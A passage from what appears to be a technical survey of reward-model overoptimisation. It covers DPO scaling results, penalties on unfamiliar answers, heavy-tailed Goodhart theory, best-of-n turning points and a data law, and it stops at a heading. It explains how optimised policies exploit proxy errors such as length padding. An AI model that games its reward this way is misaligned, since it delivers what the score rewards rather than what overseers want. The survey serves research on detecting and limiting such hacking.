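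Another problem is that pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less. In some, the ensemble members share one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added modules. In others, developers average the weights of several reward models into one. Because these versions share a pretrained model, they lose the diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

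### Training directly on preferences

If a policy exploits the errors of its reward model, one might try to do without the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

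r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore the ideal policy for some reward, which one can read off from its probabilities. The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in their difference. Inserting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred)/π₀(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ] ).

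Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It doesn't use a separate reward model, newly generated answers or reinforcement learning.

The coefficient β determines how far the policy has to move. The bracket has to reach 2 for the policy to predict a rater's choice with 88% confidence. With β = 0.5, the odds between the two summaries must change by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. If each summary is 40 tokens long, the larger factor works out to a change of only about 28% per token. A small β thus gives the policy a large KL budget, meaning that it can end training far from its starting point.

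In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods still overoptimise. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset, and the policies' win rate served as the gold reward.

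Besides DPO, they tested two other losses, IPO and SLiC. All three depend on the expression inside σ, called the gap here. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO uses (gap − 1)², which is lowest when the gap is exactly 1, and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − gap), which gives no incentive to widen the gap beyond 1.

With all three, a larger KL budget first raised the win rate and then lowered it. With the larger budgets, the win rate peaked after the policy had seen 25% of the data and fell during the rest of the first pass, while the KL divergence kept growing, so repeating the data too often can't be the cause. The researchers saw similar humps for DPO and SLiC with a different model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on Anthropic's assistant data. Each evaluation in the main experiment used 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near a win rate of 50%, so small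 dips in a single curve could be noise.

### Does the 2022 law fit?

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement-learning formula, d(a − b·log d), to their win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This is striking because their method uses no reinforcement learning, but the comparison favours the formula, because gains tend to grow with the square root of the divergence at first and a quadratic in the divergence can't reproduce that steep start.

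A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula with the logarithm. The best-of-n law, d(a − b·d), is itself a quadratic in d, so these data don't distinguish between the two laws from 2022. They support a rise and then a fall as d grows for a third kind of training, but not the logarithm in particular.

### Smaller models and the length correction

With the same β, the 1-billion-parameter policy reached a much higher KL divergence and a lower win rate than the larger policies, and it began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none.

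This seems to conflict with the 2022 result, in which policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models did allow more optimisation in 2022.

Rafailov and colleagues then measured how much of this implicit reward depended on length by fitting a straight line to log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] against the length of the answer. Length explained much more of the variation for the smallest policy than for the two larger ones, and more under small KL budgets than under large ones. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that predicts people's choices.

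The researchers tried correcting for length while training the 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a method that adjusts the DPO objective for differences in length. The win rate still rose and then fell. The corrected policy did better when the evaluation also adjusted for length, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL budgets, and the correction may have made the overoptimisation worse. Length was evidently only one of the features that the policy could exploit, so correcting for it changed the shape of the curve without flattening it.

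### Why a policy can overoptimise without a reward model

The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so it does not determine how probable each of the other answers becomes. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with one prompt and three possible answers. One rater prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second, and nobody has rated the third. If the starting policy gives the first two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and the unrated answer 98%.

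Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, which leaves a lot of room for probability to move to answers outside the data. DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so other answers must become more probable. In small artificial problems with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that the data did not contain. Some of this movement is necessary for improvement. In the summarisation runs, the win rate first rose as the preferred answers became less probable, and fell only later.

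For policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who wants to stop training when the win rate peaks therefore has to generate answers and have them judged. This is less urgent with IPO, but IPO also ended at lower KL divergences for the same β, so part of its advantage probably comes from optimising less.

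### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tried to detect which answers in best-of-n a reward model is likely to score incorrectly. Their method, pessimistic best-of-n, lowers an answer's score in proportion to how unfamiliar the answer is. It needs only one reward model and leaves it unchanged.

The method has four steps.

1. Take the internal activations of the reward model, a list of numbers that it computes for each answer on the way to a score.
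2. Train a second, simpler network, the predictor, to reproduce those activations for typical answers from the policy. This needs prompts but no labels.
3. For a new answer, measure the squared difference between the predictor's output and the real activations. The difference is small for answers like those in the predictor's training data and tends to be large for others.
4. Put the reward and this error on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the reward, and keep the answer with the highest result.

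In reinforcement learning, an agent can earn a bonus for reaching states that such a predictor gets wrong because they are new to it. The idea reverses this technique by treating novelty in best-of-n as a reason for distrust.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. They drew up to 512 answers per problem, or 5.2 nats, and trained the predictor on answers to other problems from the same collection. They applied that predictor, without retraining it, to harder mathematics and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

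| Problems | How the answer is chosen | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Reward only | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Reward minus unfamiliarity | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Familiarity only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | Reward only | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| Harder mathematics | Reward minus unfamiliarity | 12.3% | 10.1% |
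| Harder mathematics | Familiarity only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward only | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward minus unfamiliarity | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Familiarity only | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On grade-school problems, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and reduced the fall after the peak from 7.7 points to 1.5. Early stopping alone could not match this, because ordinary best-of-n is less accurate than the penalised version even at its best n. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improved monotonically with n, but their figures include the 1.5-point fall. They also report a 15.5% improvement, which compares the penalised version's peak with the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n at 512 samples. With both at 512 samples, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%.

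Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a marker, and one of the researchers' examples of a high-scoring wrong answer ignored this instruction. They note that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but not all follow the format, and that selecting familiar answers at least filters out the badly formatted ones. A simple check for the marker might achieve some of the same improvement and would be a useful comparison.

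The results on the other two sets of problems are less encouraging than they look, because the penalty helped mainly by reducing the influence of an unreliable reward model. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward altogether worked best on both sets. Any weight on the reward model's score did harm, so a developer with a reward model this unreliable needs a better one.

Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model reproduced its activations more closely than simpler predictors did, but they gave lower accuracy at 512 samples, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the simpler ones. A predictor that is too good also reproduces the activations of strange answers, so its error no longer identifies them. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network reduced accuracy at 512 samples from 81.0% to at most 74.9%.

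Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting. An answer is a list of normally distributed features, the true reward depends on a few of them, and the reward model scores those correctly but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ, ordinary best-of-n gains about

ρ · σ · √(2 log n)

in true reward when n is large, where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. This keeps growing with n, so the setting contains a shortfall but no decline. The proof shows that a penalty on irrelevant features can recover nearly all of the shortfall as n grows, but it doesn't explain the falling accuracy in the experiments.

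An earlier method limits how far the selected answers as a whole may depart from the policy's usual ones. Yu and colleagues report that it kept accuracy from falling as n grew but rarely beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n, so its effect was close to that of early stopping. Penalising individual answers leaves more room for improvement, because an answer can be rare under the policy and still be familiar to the predictor.

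That advantage could shrink in reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues did not test. As training changes the policy, its ordinary answers become less like those the predictor was trained on, so the penalty would discourage useful changes along with harmful ones. Retraining the predictor could prevent this, but it might also make the policy's new reward hacks familiar to the predictor, which would weaken the penalty on them.

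## Why the true reward turns down: theories from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 formulas describe a gold reward that rises and then falls, but Gao and colleagues found them by trial and error, so they don't explain the fall. Several later explanations start from the equation

U = V + X,

where U is an output's proxy reward, V is its true reward (the quantity that a gold reward stands in for) and X is the proxy's error. Optimisation favours outputs with a high U. Whether this eventually lowers V depends on how often large errors occur and on which outputs they occur in.

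### Normal noise gives a shortfall but no peak

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². An output with a proxy reward of u may owe it to any mixture of quality and error. The probability density of a true reward v together with an error u − v is proportional to

exp( −v² / (2σ_V²) − (u − v)² / (2σ_X²) ).

As a function of v, this is another normal curve. Its centre lies where the slope of the exponent is zero, which gives

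average V at proxy reward u = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 outputs has an average proxy reward of about 3.5 and an average true reward of about 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. Gao and colleagues used a version of this calculation in 2022 to explain regressional Goodhart. Because the average true reward rises in proportion to the proxy reward, this model can't explain why the true reward peaks and then falls, however noisy the proxy is.

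A very high score usually comes from a good answer whose score was also raised by error, because large deviations are so rare in a normal distribution. Two deviations of 2 standard deviations each are about 55 times as likely as one of 4 and one of zero.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If a proxy's error has such a distribution, a very high proxy score is more likely to come from a huge error alone than from a large error combined with high quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of outputs above a proxy threshold falls back towards the average of all outputs as the threshold rises.

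In this example, the true reward is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but the error follows Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a variance of 3. The table compares this error with normal error of the same variance.

| Proxy reward | Average true reward, normal noise | Average true reward, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
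| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 0.04 |

Heavy-tailed noise does make the true reward peak and then fall. About one error in a thousand exceeds 10, whereas the chance of a true reward above 10 is less than one in 10²², so an output with a proxy reward of 10 is almost certainly an ordinary output with a huge error. Up to a proxy reward of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better of the two, because most of its errors are small. A developer who tested it only with light optimisation would see no sign of the problem.

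This model also sets a floor. The true reward sinks back to its starting level, whereas the 2022 formulas eventually fall below it.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Kwa and colleagues also proved that a KL penalty offers no guarantee when the proxy reward has a heavy tail. For any average proxy reward, however high, there is a policy that reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

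The construction is simple. Pick a very high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs add at least about c to the average reward. Their cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / the original chance of exceeding t).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t increases while the gain stays the same.

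Suppose that the proxy reward follows the same t distribution. A policy that scores above 1,000 on one answer in 100 raises its average proxy reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million on one answer in 100,000 gives about the same gain with only 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward were normal with the same variance, a 15-point gain would require at least 37.5 nats. If the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, it can rise by at most 0.02 at 0.0003 nats, according to the limit σ·√(2·KL).

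The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would grow, so the true reward could still improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. Once rare, enormous errors supply most of the reward, a policy can gain more by making those errors larger than by keeping its other answers good, and the fixed divergence limits how much it can do of both.

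Bounding the reward removes the problem, since no error can then be enormous, but it can create a different flaw. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the designers clip those profits, the agent gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

To find out whether this happens in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Both sets of scores looked approximately normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify.

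Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed for attacks on language models. The best sequence scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 points, whereas the theorem describes enormous rewards for a very small move. But the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

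Kwa and colleagues' other theorems imply that the true reward keeps rising if it has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. But it fell in the 2022 experiment. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors were not independent of the true reward. They also suggest that a stronger search might find a heavy tail in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had one even if the open models did not.

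### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues show how much the independence assumption matters with an example in which the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds normal noise with a variance of 4 if an answer's true reward is within 1 of the average, and is exact otherwise. The error is light-tailed, and the proxy is unbiased in the usual sense because the error averages zero at every level of true reward.

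The average true reward is nevertheless 0.87 among answers with a proxy reward of 2, 0.45 at a proxy reward of 3 and 0.29 at 4. Answers that deserve a 4 are so rare that nearly all answers with that score are mediocre ones with a lucky error. At still higher scores the average slowly rises again, because a slightly better mediocre answer needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. The limit is 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Their conclusion that the true reward doesn't grow without limit still holds.

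With language models, the dependence between the proxy's error and the true reward is probably more direct. Padding an answer raises the error and, past some length, lowers the true reward, so selecting for large errors also selects for worse answers. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that high-error outputs may have features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. They say more research is needed to explain why.

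A dependence of this kind can reproduce the best-of-n law from 2022. Measure the proxy reward z in standard deviations and suppose that the average true reward at z is

A·z − B·z².

If the proxy reward is normal, the best of n outputs scores about √2 · d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Substituting this for z gives a true reward of roughly

√2·A·d − 2B·d²,

which has the form d(a − b·d). The law is what one would expect if, past some score, the proxy's highest-scoring outputs got steadily worse. This doesn't show why they get worse, and other assumptions might produce curves that look the same over the measured range.

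### Trade-offs that bind late

The true reward can also fall when the proxy contains no noise. For example, an answer might contain x units of information and y units of padding, where padding takes half as much effort per unit as information. Effort is limited by x + 0.5y ≤ 1. The true reward is x, while the proxy reward is x + y because it counts both.

Starting from an empty answer, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add information and padding in equal amounts. Both rewards rise until the effort runs out at x = y = 0.67. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace information with padding, and each unit of information removed frees enough effort for two units of padding. Training ends at x = 0 and y = 2, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

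Karwowski, Bai and colleagues developed this geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for any reinforcement-learning problem with finitely many states and actions. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in which to move. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving through the interior along the proxy direction raises both rewards. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. With every such turn, the proxy reward gained per unit of movement shrinks and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

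They tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a decline is common in these environments but far from inevitable, even when the proxy is wrong. The figure depends on how they generated the rewards and is weak evidence of how often language models overoptimise.

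The geometry also gives a stopping rule for a developer who knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the padding example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The gain drops from 1.41 to 0.45 when the effort runs out, so the rule stops training exactly where the true reward turns down, at 0.67.

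In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule guards against a decline in every possible true reward within the angle θ, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. A developer also has to know θ and measure how often the policy visits each state, which is resource-intensive in a large environment.

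### How many times can a best-of-n curve turn?

Best-of-n is easier to analyse because the starting policy never changes. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs with rank u, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score below them. The best of n has rank density n·u^(n−1), so its average true reward is

f(n) = the integral of r(u) · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1.

As n grows, best-of-n selection puts more weight on the responses that the proxy reward scores highest. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. If so, a developer who has seen it rise and then fall doesn't need to check larger values of n for a second rise.

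The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for outputs below the top 10% by proxy, 0 for most of the top 10%, 1 again between the top 1% and the top 0.1%, and 0 above that. Then

f(n) = 0.9ⁿ + 0.999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ.

This falls from 0.91 at n = 1 to 0.27 at n = 26, rises to 0.70 at about n = 250, and then falls towards zero. The theorem does hold if r(u) itself turns at most once, because averaging with these densities cannot add a turn. That assumption is reasonable for many proxies, though a reward model with several separate flaws could violate it.

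With that condition added, the true reward can follow only four patterns as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. Khalaf and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking and the third "reward grokking". They determine the pattern from the slope of r(u) at the lowest and highest ranks. Hacking requires the true reward to rise with rank at the bottom of the proxy's ranking and fall at the top.

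The slope at the bottom describes values of n near zero, however, and nobody can draw fewer than one output. A more useful test compares n = 1 with n = 2:

f(2) − f(1) = the integral of r(u) · (2u − 1) from 0 to 1,

which is twice the covariance between the true reward and the rank. The second sample therefore helps exactly when the proxy's ranking correlates positively with the true reward. A proxy can pass this test and still rank its top few outputs badly, which is all that a later decline requires.

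The true reward can turn down even if the proxy misleads on only a few outputs. Suppose the true reward equals the rank up to 0.95 and then falls linearly to zero at rank 1, so that the proxy misleads only in the top 5%. The average true reward is 0.48 for a single output, peaks at 0.72 with n = 6 and drops to 0.34 with n = 50, which is worse than not selecting at all.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, reversing the relation between proxy and true reward among the highest-scoring answers. They also trained reward models with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model and applied them to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. They built no flaw into these smaller models by hand, but with some of them the true reward still rose and then fell.

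Their remedy, HedgeTune, finds the peak in true reward from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards. It can tune n in ordinary best-of-n or λ in soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy reward). A small λ keeps selection weak even when n is large. In the experiment on one prompt, with errors in the top 5% of answers, tuning λ raised the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. Because the method needs true rewards for calibration, it helps most when a developer can afford an expensive judge for the calibration sample but not for every answer.

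The same reasoning applies to the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β). Lowering β also shifts weight steadily towards high proxy rewards, so the true reward turns at most once if r(u) does. Actual reinforcement learning shifts weight less steadily, so it has no such guarantee.

### The best wrong answer against the best right one

For problems with checkable answers, r(u) is the share of answers at rank u that are right. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Best-of-n succeeds only if the right answer scores higher.

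Suppose that right answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. When n is small, the means matter most. When n is large, the spread matters more, because the highest of n normal scores grows roughly as

μ + σ·√(2 log n).

If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the best wrong answer eventually catches up. Setting the two expressions equal gives

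√(2 log n) = (μ_c − μ_w) / (σ_w − σ_c),

and therefore

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. Halving the difference between the standard deviations quadruples the exponent, so a small error in estimating either one can change n* enormously.

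The ratio of two normal densities turns only once as the score rises, so the share of right answers does too, and the four courses follow directly:

| Accuracy as n grows | Mean score of right answers | Spread of right answers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Higher than wrong answers' | At least as large |
| Rises, then falls | Higher | Smaller |
| Falls, then rises | Lower | Larger |
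| Falls throughout | Lower | No larger |

Yano and colleagues note that n* is a scale for the crossover and not the exact best number of samples. The two can differ widely. If 10% of answers are right, accuracy in the example with a spread of 1.5 peaks at 17% near n = 7, which matches the formula. With a spread of 1.25, the formula gives n* of about 3,000, but accuracy peaks at 24% near n = 50 and has already fallen to 17% by n = 3,000. In this second case, right answers are most common relative to wrong ones at a score of about 2.8, which the top 1.6% of answers exceed. As n grows, the highest score passes that point long before the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one.

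Even when best-of-n selection converges on right answers as n grows, it may do so slowly. If 10% of answers are right and the selector is perfect, about seven more samples halve the chance of failure. With a reward model, Yano and colleagues show that the chance of failure falls roughly as a power of n, so each halving requires multiplying the number of samples by a constant factor rather than adding a few.

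### Tests on real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on an existing collection of answers to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The collection had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. They scored the answers with six reward models. Right answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers in 89% of cases, and in 71% the wrong answers' scores were also more spread out. According to the theory, this combination leads to hacking.

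Hacking was less widespread than one would expect from the 71% figure. For the four reward models with detailed results, accuracy over all problems was still rising at n = 8,192, so many crossovers may occur only at larger n. The formula also treats all spread in the scores alike, although only spread at the top of the scale helps a wrong answer win. When Llama 3 answered grade-school problems, the wrong answers' scores had a longer tail on the low side with all six reward models. The scores are often not normally distributed either. For one reward model on one benchmark, only about 5% of the sets of wrong answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality.

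The formula needs to know which answers are right, so Yano and colleagues designed a stopping rule that does without labels:

1. Draw at least 32 answers and score them.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers.
3. If the other distribution has the larger spread, calculate n*.
4. Stop once the number of answers reaches n*, and otherwise draw more and repeat.

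The table gives the results for a budget of 8,192 answers. The last three columns cover only the problems on which hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All problems, full budget | All problems, with the rule | Hacked problems, best n from 32 up | Hacked problems, full budget | Hacked problems, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 26.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
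| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 16.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

The rule's clearest benefit is that it used 21% to 32% fewer samples with almost no change in overall accuracy. On the hacked problems, it recovered part of the lost accuracy but stayed well below the accuracy at the best n. One likely reason is that the rule targets the crossover, which can come long after the peak.

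The rule can also stop too early if the right answers have the lower mean and the larger spread, because it then classifies them as the wrong ones. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring a gap of at least 1 point between the means would reduce that to 0.4%, but the rule would then miss some cases where stopping helps.

### A checker that can only pass or fail

The contest changes when a program gives every answer either a pass or a fail. A wrong answer can then tie with a right one but never outscore it. Suppose that 10% of answers are right and all of them pass, and that 5% of wrong answers also pass. Passing wrong answers make up 4.5% of the total, so the share of passing answers that are right is

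0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045) = 69%.

Best-of-n picks at random among the answers that pass. Its accuracy is 69% times the chance that at least one answer passes, or

0.69 · (1 − 0.855ⁿ).

This is 10% for a single answer, 55% for 10 and 66% for 20, then levels off near 69%. More samples can't lower it, whereas the graded verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained lost accuracy beyond 400 samples.

In general, if a share p of answers is right, and the checker passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the ceiling is

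p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

Reducing f from 5% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 69% to 92%. Reducing f matters most on hard problems. If only 1% of answers are right, a checker that passes 5% of wrong ones has a ceiling of 17%.

The plateau depends on the starting policy staying fixed. Unlike selection, reinforcement learning can make flawed answers (4.5% of all answers) more common relative to correct ones (10%), if flawed answers are easier to learn.

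### How much damage a small average error can hide

Developers usually know a reward model's average error better than the shape of its tails. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues show how little the average guarantees. They construct a case in which the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the best achievable policy's by at least about

0.17 · ε · √n,

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error.

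A simplified version shows where the square root comes from. Imagine one bad answer that the starting policy writes with probability 3/n. Among n samples, it turns up at least once with a probability above 95%. If the reward model overrates it by an amount Δ and makes no other mistakes, its mean squared error is only

ε² = 3Δ²/n.

The error on that one answer can therefore be as large as ε·√(n/3). A larger search reaches rarer answers, and the reward model can be more wrong on rarer answers without visibly changing its average error.

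With ε = 0.05, the shortfall in the constructed case is at least 0.08 at n = 100 and at least 0.84 at n = 10,000. To keep the same bound while searching 100 times as many answers, a developer would need a reward model with a tenth of the error. This is a worst case, built to make best-of-n fail, and real errors may be spread more evenly. If the true reward keeps rising up to the highest proxy ranks, larger searches still help.

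According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes rejection sampling as an alternative to best-of-n. The developer accepts or rejects each drawn answer at random, with a probability that depends on its score, so an overrated answer is not necessarily chosen every time it appears. Khalaf and colleagues object that the methods proposed so far require extra samples or estimates of additional quantities, such as divergence from the starting policy.

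## How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports: the 2026 data law

A reward model trained on few comparisons should support less optimisation than one trained on many, but in 2022 Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much less. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. According to their law, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

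√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. While K is below log M, the gain follows the familiar square root of the KL divergence. Above log M the data set the limit, and a larger budget doesn't help.

### A model of choosing among compared answers

The law comes from a deliberately simple model. The model has a long list of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. For a given prompt, each response is relevant with probability p, regardless of its reward, so p represents how useful comparisons gathered on one prompt are for another.

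Annotators compare M pairs of responses, which are chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy picks a relevant response independently of the rewards, so its average gold reward is μ. The optimised policy can use the comparisons and may move up to K nats from the starting policy. The gain is the optimised policy's average gold reward minus μ.

### Two limits on the gain

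The first limit comes from the KL budget. Under the starting policy, the reward of the chosen response is normal with standard deviation s, so the upper limit that Mroueh proved applies:

gain ≤ s·√(2K).

Aouad and his co-authors trace this limit to a concern in statistics about analysts who try many analyses and report the most striking one. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows that the amount of information about the data used to choose the reported result limits how biased that result can be. A policy that picks high-scoring answers resembles such an analyst.

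The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which at most 2pM are relevant on average. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average and adds nothing. The gain therefore can't exceed the average of Z, where Z is the largest value of (reward − μ) among the relevant responses that annotators compared, or zero if none is positive. For every positive number t,

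e^(t·E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM·e^(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²s²/2).

The first step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second replaces the largest term by the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + t·s²/2,

and at the best choice of t, √(2·log(1 + 2pM))/s, the right-hand side equals the first limit with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. Both limits apply at once, so

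gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)] ).

The proof doesn't depend on how developers turn the comparisons into a reward model. It also covers noisy labels, since noise can't add information about responses that nobody compared.

### How slowly the ceiling rises

Suppose that p = 0.01, an invented value.

| Comparisons (M) | KL that the data support | Ceiling on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9 s |
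| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6 s |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2 s |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7 s |

Increasing the data a hundredfold, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only 45%. Each tenfold increase supports another 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. Since p and M appear only as a product, raising p to 0.1 would help as much as collecting ten times the data. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so developers can't yet use the formula to calculate how many nats a particular set of comparisons supports.

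The ceiling is also well above the gain that can be shown to be achievable with the data. To prove that gains of this order are possible, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses, comparing each with every other. With 300,000 comparisons, this method ranks 775 responses, of which about eight are relevant to a given prompt. The best of eight is on average only 1.4 s above the mean.

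Spreading the comparisons more thinly works better here. If annotators compare each of 12,000 responses with 50 others chosen at random, which also takes 300,000 comparisons, picking the relevant response with the most wins gains about 2.2 s. With 3,000 comparisons, spread over 1,200 responses with five opponents each, the same rule gains about 1.2 s. Under this design, a hundredfold increase in data nearly doubles the gain, although the ceiling rises by less than half. The paper's upper and lower bounds come within its stated factor of √2 of each other only in the limit of very large datasets. For p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by a factor of about 2.

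### The experiment

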